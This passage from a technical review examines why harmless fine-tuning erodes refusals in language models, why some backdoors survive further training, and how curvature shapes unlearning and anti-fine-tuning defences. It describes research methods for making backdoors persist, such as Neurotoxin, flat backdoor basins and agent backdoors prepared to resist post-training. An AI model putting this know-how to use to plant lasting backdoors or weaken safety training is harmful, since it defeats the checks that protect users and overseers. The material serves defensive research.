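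They then defined an overlap score, wᵀFw, where w is the weight difference of one matrix, compressed in the same way. The score is twice the damage that the quadratic formula predicts. They present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the finished weight difference, so it can be used only after training, though still before a safety test.

They fine-tuned two small models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets. They trained either all the weights or only small low-rank matrices added to the model, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

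| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
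| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trainable, the score was high for the bad medical advice and the harmful answers and much lower for the first three datasets. But Alpaca Top 100 scored like the harmless datasets, even though it did nearly as much damage as the bad advice. Earlier researchers had selected its examples, which are harmless, because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones. This case matters most for the puzzle because, unlike the bad medical advice, the data is harmless. The score was also low for school mathematics, although training on it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

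With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which Fisher information measured on the original model would not describe well.

Their experiments did not test the fourth-power law, which would require measuring harm repeatedly during training. They also did not measure γ, arguing that second-order analysis takes too much compute. But Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, and its Fisher-weighted length can be computed from just its inner products with the safety gradients, so a direct test looks feasible.

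### A flatter safety loss that breaks anyway

Guo and colleagues measured the safety Fisher before alignment, after alignment, and after harmless fine-tuning. They used harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers, and recorded the largest eigenvalue for each weight matrix. As a control, they repeated the measurements using science questions and a model trained to answer them.

Safety was more concentrated than science knowledge. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science. Both figures come from 100 examples, so sample size does not explain the difference.

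Alignment made the safety loss flatter, lowering its largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then flattened the loss further in the middle layers, but raised its largest eigenvalue by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's output projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward result back into the model's running state. For science, the largest eigenvalue in that matrix rose by a factor of 1.2.

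Guo and colleagues infer that alignment mainly builds a connection in the late layers between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. On this account, harmless fine-tuning disrupts the connection but leaves the recognition intact. The models in the table had safety training on 10,000 examples and gave no unsafe answers before the harmless fine-tuning. ASAM is a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that scales its neighbourhood to the size of each weight. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 63.1% on the MMLU exam questions and Qwen scored 73.7%.

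| Model and method | Unsafe answers, 100 examples (%) | Unsafe answers, 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU, 100 examples (%) | MMLU, 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 59.6 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama, ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama, LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, all weights | 67.5 | 57.6 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 | 72.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

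The Llama runs are weaker evidence that safety training is especially fragile, because 100 examples cut the exam score by 16 points and 5,000 brought it close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training that harsh damages many behaviors, and refusal may be only one of them. Qwen is stronger evidence because after 100 examples it had lost only five points on the exam but gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the harmful requests. A test of only its general abilities could easily miss the change.

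LoRA and ASAM reduced the early damage, but their protection weakened with more data in all four cases. ASAM steers training toward regions where the fine-tuning loss is flat, but the safety loss may not be flat there. LoRA is also unreliable, since in Springer and colleagues' experiments it harmed Qwen about as much as training all the weights did, and on risky financial advice it harmed Llama more than training all the weights did.

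### Do the harmless examples conflict with safety?

A simpler explanation is that some harmless examples have gradients that directly oppose safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by this conflict, then fine-tuning Llama models on the 100 examples with the least. With the first method, 53% to 55% of answers were still unsafe, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, 62% to 71% were unsafe, and in one of the three models the low-conflict examples did more harm than random ones. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it.

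Harmless examples may also weaken refusals by rewarding compliance. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) isolates this possibility by rewriting harmless instructions so that the aligned model at first refuses them, while keeping the ordinary answers as training targets. It then examines when the learned shift from refusing to complying carries over to harmful requests. When the shift carries over, the update affects refusals from the first step, even if the training path does not bend.

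Other evidence challenges the idea that "unrelated" training can use separate directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the weight difference between a base model and its aligned version and found the main directions of each matrix. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the update in those directions. Neither kind of update was concentrated there, but that part improved the mathematics, or made the answers more harmful, more than an equally large part in random directions did.

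They also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting update that lay in the main alignment directions, which reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. This happened across five models, and the main directions of the useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than with the alignment update.

These results seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding of separable regions, perhaps because the two studies selected regions differently. Wei and colleagues looked for parts of the model that matter for safety but not for usefulness, while Ponkshe and colleagues started from the largest changes made by alignment, which also teaches a model to follow instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues' result suggests that the directions through which training changes behaviour most easily are common to many tasks, though it doesn't rule out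 a few directions that are sharp only for refusals. If so, the random-direction calculation is a poor guide.

### Does low curvature mean robust refusals?

Springer et al. and Guo et al. agree that safety is concentrated in few directions, but they describe its curvature differently. Springer et al. attribute the fragility of safety to the aligned model being sharp in those directions. In Guo et al.'s account, alignment makes the model much flatter, and the sharpness returns when the refusals fail. Both can be right about concentration, which depends on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. But for a given drift, the damage in the bound from Springer et al. is proportional to the curvature, so a hundredfold reduction in curvature should have made refusals much more durable.

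Extra safety training made little difference. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of the harmful requests. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples lowered this to 59.6%, and training on 256 examples raised it to 85.7%.

The curvature may be low largely because the model gives refusals very high probability. Guo and colleagues do not say this, but it can be inferred from how they measured curvature. They used an empirical Fisher with refusals as the labels, which shrinks as the model gives those labels higher probability. If the first token in the earlier two-token model stands for a refusal, raising its probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the true Fisher about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099, and the empirical Fisher a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

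The weight θ must fall by 2.2 to bring the probability of refusal from 0.9 down to one half, and by 4.6 to bring it down from 0.99. That is only about twice as far, so the refusal does not become a hundred times harder to undo. The quadratic formula is also misleading over the longer distance, where it predicts a KL divergence of 0.10 nats while the true value is 0.64.

If this inference is right, the renewed sharpness in the last layer could be a result of failing refusals rather than their cause. In the two-token model, curvature rises as the refusal probability falls from 0.99 towards one half. Guo and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, so they could not tell whether the sharpness or the unsafe answers came first.

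Confidence does not explain everything, though. If it did, the curvature should have risen in every layer when the model lost its refusals, but the middle layers became even flatter. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from the model's own predictions, and at several points during training, would help separate the two explanations.

### Is the refusal still in the model?

Guo and colleagues also looked at activations. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into token scores, as though that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the model complied.

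They then copied the internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing, and copying in the reverse direction removed that preference. Only a rescaling and the conversion to token scores remain after that layer, so copying the state there almost amounts to copying the answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a fault in the final layer than it seems. The rising refusal score is better evidence that some of the mechanism survives.

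The quick recovery of safety supports the same conclusion. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without changing any weights, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with more safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with less. The recovered models did about as well as before on most ability tests, but those tests use multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which may not show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

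*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on a single safety example can restore a model's safety, even after fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. It attributes this to safety gradients that lie in a small subspace and directly oppose the harmful gradients.

The decay formula helps explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to regain. Harmless data contain no harmful requests, so the fine-tuning loss may have no slope that keeps refusals in place. Once refusals are lost, a loss that rewards refusing is steep. In the two-token model, its slope is 0.01 when the refusal probability is 0.99 and 0.9 when the probability is 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the first steps of recovery training are therefore about ninety times as large at 0.1 as they would be at 0.99.

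### Restoring refusals through flat directions

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence that safety structure persists. They measured the loss on each of a set of harmful texts before and after harmless fine-tuning. The correlation between the two was between 0.85 and 0.995 for three models, whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA. For other kinds of text, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. The paper's first version, from November 2025, also included a Mistral model and a Gemma model, whose correlations on harmful text were lower, at 0.77 and 0.80.

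They also moved the weights of a Llama model along two directions and mapped how the loss curved. The pattern of curvature for harmful text differed by only 1.46% between the original and fine-tuned models, compared with 20.37% for general text.

They conclude that fine-tuning does not erase safety behaviour but moves it to less influential regions. The correlations alone do not establish this. The harmful texts come from a list of instructions, so their loss may depend more on how predictable the wording is than on whether the model would refuse. A LoRA-tuned Llama model had a correlation of 0.995, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

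Their restoration method provides stronger evidence. It raises the loss on harmful text while letting the loss on the fine-tuning task rise by at most 0.1. The direction of each update is

H⁻¹g

where g is now the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the task loss. This has the same form as the update that RepSelect approximates for unlearning, so it favours directions that are flat for the task. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible at this size, so they estimate it from about ten pairs of small weight changes and the resulting changes in gradient, and update only the LoRA matrices. Some of those pairs come from harmful text, which means that the estimate does not describe the task loss alone.

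After three rounds, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 3.0% on Llama 3.1, from 24.7% to 1.5% on Qwen and from 21.4% to zero on Llama 2. Performance on the task and on most other tests changed little. Recovery was weaker when all the weights had been fine-tuned. There, the rate fell from 42% to 10.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 52% to 22.5% on Llama 2.

Raising the loss on harmful text is not enough to prevent harmful answers. A standard unlearning method reached a higher loss than the curvature-aware method, but 22% of the model's answers were still harmful, probably because a model can make one harmful text unlikely without refusing the request.

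The restored refusals were also shallow. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the restored Llama 3.1 model continued harmfully in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model and 47.4% for the original. As in the "I'm sorry" result, the first few words largely determined what followed.

Bach and colleagues found that restoration widened the "safe basin", the neighbourhood of weights in which a model keeps refusing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes an explanation of safety loss in which fine-tuning pushes the weights out of this basin when the best weights for the task lie outside it. But Bach and colleagues measured the basin's width along random directions, and the random-direction calculation shows that a model can withstand large random changes and still stop refusing after a much smaller change made by training.

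## Why do some backdoors survive further training?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's refusals in a few dozen steps, yet it leaves some backdoors almost intact. People often confuse the two common explanations because both involve flatness. The first is that the backdoor sits in weights that barely affect the clean loss, which is the loss on ordinary examples without the trigger. Ordinary training then produces almost no gradient for those weights, so they barely change. The second is that the backdoor loss, measured on inputs that contain the trigger with the attacker's chosen response as the target, stays low across a whole neighbourhood of weights. Training can then move the weights within that neighbourhood without disabling the backdoor.

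The decay formula separates the two. Suppose a backdoor is an edit of length 1 along a direction in which the clean loss has curvature λ and its lowest point at the original weights. After t steps of clean training with step size s, the weights have moved back by

d = 1 − e^(−sλt)

If the backdoor loss started near zero and has curvature κ, it has now risen to ½κd². The attack succeeds half the time when this loss reaches 0.69 nats. With κ = 100, that happens at d = 0.12, which takes 25 steps if s = 0.005 and λ = 1. Reducing λ to 0.01 makes the weights move a hundred times more slowly, so it takes 2,500 steps. If λ stays at 1 and κ is reduced to 4, the weights must move 0.59 before the success rate falls to half, which takes about 180 steps.

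A low κ gives a backdoor only limited protection. The original model had no backdoor, so the backdoor loss must be high at d = 1, however flat it is near d = 0. A flat region therefore helps most when later training stops early or moves toward weights other than the original ones, as fine-tuning for a new task often does.

### Weights that ordinary training rarely moves

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) presents a backdoor attack on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and a server averages their updates. An attacker who controls a few devices can insert a backdoor, but it usually fades once those devices stop taking part. Most of the honest devices' combined gradient falls on a small share of the weights, so Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in the other weights. Across four language tasks and six image tasks, its backdoors mostly lasted two to five times as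 long as ordinary ones. In one test on next-word prediction, attack success stayed above 50% for 67 rounds of training, compared with 11 for an ordinary backdoor.

A further test supports this explanation. When the server added a little random noise to every weight, the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell only from 17 to 13. Noise moves all the weights equally, including the ones that honest training leaves alone, so it removes part of the advantage of placing a backdoor in those weights.

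A flatter backdoor loss may also have helped the backdoors last. On an image task, Zhang, Panda and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the backdoor loss's Hessian and the sum of its eigenvalues were both smaller with Neurotoxin than with the ordinary attack. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the longer survival came from this flatness and how much came from the clean loss having small gradients on the edited weights.

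Flat directions also differ from weights with small gradients, because they are usually mixtures of many weights. The honest devices in these tests kept training on the same task. Fine-tuning a model for a different task might well move weights that previously had small gradients.

### A backdoor loss that stays low nearby

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) combines sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with continual learning, a family of techniques that stop a network from forgetting an earlier task, in image classifiers. The paper justifies this with a bound much like the formula above, under which fine-tuning can raise the backdoor loss by at most half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights move.

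They also tested the two ingredients separately. The table shows the attack's success rate (%) after four defences that use clean data on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In distillation, a fine-tuned copy of the model guides the repair.

| Backdoor | Mild fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning | Distillation | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
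| With SAM only | 28.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| With continual learning only | 96.3 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 6.1 |
| With both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SAM alone hardly helped backdoors survive the first three defences, but continual learning alone helped a great deal. Pham and colleagues' explanation is that their models already fit the clean data well, so fine-tuning started with small gradients and did not move the weights far, which kept the distance in their bound small. This explanation has little to do with a flat backdoor loss. They measured the gradients but inferred the low curvature from the use of SAM. The table therefore suggests that a flat region mattered mainly when the clean loss also had little slope.

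For language models, the main evidence comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*. They changed the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts and measured the backdoor loss. Conventional backdoors often sat in a narrow, sharp basin of this loss. Even the modest weight changes from clean fine-tuning could move the model out of the basin, and many of these backdoors disappeared. Backdoors in a broader basin kept a high success rate through later training on sentiment analysis, mathematics or general instructions.

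Zhao and colleagues also explain why ordinary SAM may not work well enough in a language model. A backdoor typically depends on a small, sensitive part of the weights. SAM spreads its test movements over all the weights, so in a model with a billion of them, very little of the movement reaches that part. Random drift looked harmless to refusals for the same reason.

Their models had only 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, and larger models could behave differently. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that random changes to the weights harm larger models less, but that the loss still rises steeply in the worst-case directions. Whether a large model keeps a backdoor would then depend on how closely fine-tuning follows one of those directions.

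### Does ordinary fine-tuning usually remove a backdoor?

Older tests on language models gave conflicting results. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), further training on books cut the attack success rate in a model with 2.7 billion weights from 97% to 6%, the same as before the attack. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning on product and business reviews only cut the rate from 99.6% to 59% or 65%, depending on the reviews.

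Newer results are just as mixed. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, put six backdoors into each of two models with four billion weights. Attack success averaged about 99% before clean fine-tuning. Afterward, it averaged 69% in one model and 65% in the other, with standard deviations above 40 points, which suggests that fine-tuning removed some backdoors and barely weakened others.

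Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how it was put into the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on programming and mathematics problems. The persistence of conventional backdoors fell below 30% in every model. Backdoors written directly into the weights persisted almost completely, though their attack success was substantially lower. Freezing some of the weights to prevent forgetting largely preserved both the model's original skill and the backdoor, while an unrestricted update damaged both.

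*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors through two stages of training in software-engineering agents, models that edit and run code. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. One possible reason is that the model rarely meets the trigger during reinforcement learning, so the rewards don't discourage the backdoor.

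Their analysis of the supervised stage looks at slopes instead of curvature. To first order, one step of clean training changes the backdoor loss by

−s(g_b · g_c)

where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, clean training erodes the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, it strengthens the backdoor. The starting point matters as well, since a very low backdoor loss can rise a long way before the attack fails. Among models with similar gradient alignment, those with the weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success after fine-tuning and those with the strongest kept up to 95%.

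This is compatible with the curvature explanation. At the exact minimum of the backdoor loss, g_b is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and κ determines how quickly the loss rises. Zhan and colleagues caution that their formula describes only the first steps and that their comparisons held the other factor only roughly constant.

An attacker can exploit these factors. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the seven-billion-weight model to resist later training, the attack succeeded 76% of the time after both stages, instead of 20%. But the backdoors in this study had side effects. Inserting one into the largest model cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a test of ordinary performance would easily catch.

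### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning as a defence

Defenders can use SAM too, but they apply it to the clean loss. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested this on image classifiers with ten kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 95.7% before any defence, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. On a harder set of photographs, attack success fell to 1.2%, but clean accuracy dropped by about four points.

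Plain fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because the model already fits the clean data, so its gradients are tiny and its weights hardly change. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill before computing each gradient. In a bowl with curvature λ, the gradient is zero at the bottom but λρ at a distance ρ away, so the weights keep moving. Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured much larger gradients with SAM than with plain fine-tuning, especially in the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, which tended to have large weights.

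SAM gives no extra push along a direction in which the clean loss is exactly flat, because the product λρ is zero there. Backdoors trained with SAM can also defeat the defence, as the 100% in the second row of the earlier table shows. Pham and colleagues suggest that ordinary optimisers concentrate a backdoor in neurons with large weights, which sharpness-aware fine-tuning then shrinks. A backdoor trained with SAM may be spread more evenly.

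Some backdoor defenses rely on the claim that backdoored models are sharper than clean ones. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues this for a loss that pairs inputs containing the trigger with their correct answers. The backdoor loss instead pairs those inputs with the attacker's answer. A model can be sharp on the first loss and flat on the second, so the claim does not contradict the evidence for broad basins.

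### Backdoors that only seem to be gone

At least part of a backdoor can remain in the weights even when its attack success rate is low. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) cleaned image classifiers with five methods, then trained them briefly on data that included a few poisoned examples. The backdoor returned within a few epochs for all five methods. For two of the best methods, attack success recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same training, so the cleaned models must have kept part of the original.

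Min and colleagues attribute the problem to cleaned models' weights staying too close to those of the backdoored originals. They mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of its original in varying proportions. For most cleaning methods, the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time once the backdoored model made up somewhat over half of the mixture. For comparison, they cleaned other models by training them on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. Those models stayed safe until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture, and they also resisted the retraining.

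A defender rarely has the real trigger, so the paper proposes a method that uses reconstructed triggers and pushes the cleaned model further from the backdoored one. After the same retraining, attack success averaged between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the dataset and network. This test assumes that someone feeds the model poisoned examples again, which the original attacker could do but a user who fine-tunes only on clean data normally would not.

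### The best removal results for language models

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger. They compare the model's activations with and without it, find the direction that separates them, and edit the weight matrices so that they no longer write along that direction. Attack success fell from about 99% to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other. This edit was in a fairly flat direction of the clean loss, since it changed the output probabilities on clean prompts by only 0.03 and 0.11 nats per token. Clean fine-tuning changed them by more than 0.5 nats per token but left the attack success rate mostly intact.

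Backdoor directions overlapped with the directions that control refusals. In one test, deleting only the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit reduced the increase to about 6 points. The method was least effective on backdoors that made the model refuse, leaving attack success rates of up to 15.5%.

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove some backdoors even when the trigger was known. Kim and colleagues also trained the models on general instructions that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. In one model, this cut the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 0.5% or less, but two that acted only on requests for code still succeeded 84% and 91.5% of the time. The training instructions were not specifically about code, so they probably rarely activated those two backdoors.

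*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The method inserts a known backdoor, which draws the unknown one into the same part of the model's internal representation, and then trains both away. Average attack success fell to 4.4%, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.5% of the original. A related approach failed in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which tested models that retrieve documents for a search agent. The defenders' backdoor disappeared but the attacker's remained, so the two do not always merge.

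Relearning tests, which retrain a cleaned model on poisoned examples, remain harder to pass. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) ran such tests on cleaned versions of a seven-billion-weight model that answers questions about images. With earlier defences, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success. Projecting suspect directions out of the weights slowed this relearning substantially, but attack success still rose with more poisoned examples.

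## Does a flatter or a sharper loss make an edit harder to undo?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) helped some backdoors survive further training. Defenders have also applied it to unlearning, hoping to make the forgetting last. Other researchers instead advise raising a model's curvature before release to make it harder to fine-tune. These recommendations concern different curvatures. Flattening lowers the curvature along the path an attacker would take, while sharpening raises the largest curvature anywhere in the model, which limits the size of every training step.

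### Flattening the forget objective

An unlearning method minimises a forget objective, written here as u(θ), which is low when the model does badly on the forgotten material. Relearning pushes u back up. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat this as a contest. The defender chooses the weights θ, and an attacker then moves them by δ, whose length is at most ρ. The defender's problem is

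min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of u(θ + δ) ] + c·L(θ)

where L is the retain loss and c sets its importance. For small ρ, u(θ + δ) is about u(θ) + δᵀ∇u, so the attacker does best by going straight up the slope:

δ* = ρ∇u/‖∇u‖

With this δ*, the bracket becomes approximately u(θ) + ρ‖∇u‖. The gradient of the added term is ρHv, where H is the Hessian of u and v is the direction of ∇u. Minimising the whole expression therefore favours weights where u has a gentle slope and little curvature along v. This is SAM applied to the forget objective alone. In practice, each update uses the gradient of u at θ + δ*, so H doesn't need to be computed.

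At a fixed step size, low curvature should slow an attacker. Suppose u has its minimum at the unlearned weights and curvature κ along the attacker's direction. An attacker who climbs u with step size s multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 + sκ at every step, which is the decay formula with its sign reversed. With s = 0.005, increasing the distance from 0.01 to 1 takes about 21 steps if κ = 50 and about 187 if κ = 5. But the attacker can get the second case back to about 21 steps by raising s to 0.05, unless something makes larger steps unstable.

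The derivation assumes the attacker's loss is exactly −u. Real attackers lower the ordinary prediction loss on whatever texts they have, and that loss could be steep in directions where u is flat.

The neighbourhood that SAM examines is also tiny. Fan and colleagues set its radius ρ to 0.01 for models with seven billion weights. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam's first step moves each weight by about 10⁻⁵, so the weight vector moves by about 0.8, eighty times the radius. SAM can therefore protect against real fine-tuning only if u stays fairly flat well beyond this neighbourhood.

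### Results against relearning

Fan and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open language model, using three methods, each with and without SAM. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few texts from the forget set. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
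|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU + SAM | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

SAM helped most against the smallest attack. After one pass over 20 texts, the model trained with NPO had regained 17 points, while the one trained with NPO and SAM had regained only 4. After 60 texts, they had regained 37 and 29 points. SAM also helped when the later training used news, school mathematics or film reviews instead of the forgotten material. Adding SAM to NPO lowered the score on the MMLU exam questions by two points.

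RMU gained very little from SAM. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. Applying SAM's test movements to layers 1 to 7, instead of just the three edited layers, made RMU somewhat more robust.

Other ways of smoothing the objective also helped. Averaging the weights from several points in the unlearning run kept accuracy at 31% after 20 texts, almost as low as with SAM, but accuracy rose to 60% after 60 texts. Averaging the objective over random changes to the weights gave 59% after 60 texts. SAM, which uses worst-case changes instead, gave the lowest accuracy overall, which would make sense if relearning follows particular directions that random changes mostly miss.

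On the Harry Potter books, NPO cut a score for verbatim recall from 99.6 to zero. Relearning raised it to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. The result with SAM depended on the radius, ρ. With ρ = 0.001, the score after relearning was 70.9, worse than without SAM. With ρ = 0.1, it was 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 34.7 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues say that a radius this large hinders forgetting, but the recall score before relearning was zero at every radius, so the large radius seems to have damaged the retained knowledge instead.

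Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, report much smaller gains for image classifiers. They made networks forget about 5% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then retrained them for one pass on all the forgotten images. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain loss, accuracy on those images rose by 8.64 points with ordinary updates and 8.53 with adaptive SAM (ASAM). At the highest of three relearning rates, ASAM did slightly worse, with a rise of 13.02 points against 12.79 for ordinary updates. When the networks unlearned with random labels, ASAM reduced the recovery by about one point.

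Even these gains are hard to interpret, because networks unlearned with SAM often forgot less in the first place and so had less to regain. On images the original network had moderately memorised, accuracy after unlearning was 60.3% with ordinary updates and 69.5% with one setting of ASAM. Flatness acquired before unlearning didn't help. When Tang and Khanna trained the original network with ASAM, its unlearned versions regained more accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons.

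Tang and Khanna's theory may explain the weaker forgetting. In ordinary training, SAM avoids memorising the noise in individual examples. For a two-layer network, they prove that gradient ascent removes this advantage on the forget set, while SAM keeps it on the retain set. They conclude that overfitting to the forget set can help if the aim is to erase those exact examples.

They therefore designed Sharp MinMax, which trains the weights most important to the forget set towards a sharp minimum and uses SAM on the rest. It regained 8.33 points, compared with 13.10 for the same split trained with ordinary updates. This was only slightly less than the 8.64 points regained by gradient ascent without a split.

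### Raising the largest curvature

Rosati and colleagues rely on the fact that gradient descent is stable only when its step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. Raising that curvature a thousandfold makes the largest stable step a thousand times smaller, which slows progress in all the other directions too. They also considered slowing training by trapping the attacker's training run in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and noisy training can escape them. Another option was to move the model far from the weights the attacker wants, which is difficult because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

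The defender also has to keep the model's answers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues do this with spectral deformation, or SpecDef, which changes the singular values of a weight matrix. These values measure how much the matrix stretches its input in each of several perpendicular directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, then inserts a second matrix right after the first to shrink the same directions by the same factor.

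Take a matrix W with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, followed by a matrix C that changes nothing (1 and 1 on the diagonal). The input (1, 1) becomes (3, 1). SpecDef with α = 1,000 gives

W′ = diag(3000, 1) and C′ = diag(0.001, 1)

W′ turns the input into (3000, 1), and C′ turns that back into (3, 1). The output matches W's for every input because C′W′ = W.

The curvature is very different, because it depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself. Adding 0.001 to the top-left entry of C used to change the first output by 0.003 and now changes it by 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature along that entry has risen from 9 to 9,000,000, and the largest stable step size is now at most 0.00000022.

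Adam has a similar problem because it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however sharp the loss is. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step on that entry used to change the output by 0.00003 and now changes it by 0.03. With α = 1,000,000, one step would change it by 30, which is enough to wreck a model.

In language models, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices by a factor α. Doing this to ten matrices of a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by at most one point, even when α was a billion.

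They also prove that the largest singular value of a weight matrix sets a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss. How high that bound is depends on how well the matrix's main directions line up with those of the layers around it. This may explain why attention's value and output matrices gave strong protection at every depth tested, while its query and key matrices were poor choices.

### Relearning at different learning rates

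Rosati and colleagues first tested unlearned models that other groups had published. They fine-tuned each one on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on 255 others, stopping when accuracy passed 60% or after 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps over three runs, with the final accuracy in brackets where training reached 510 steps. ELM is a method for erasing concepts, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training.

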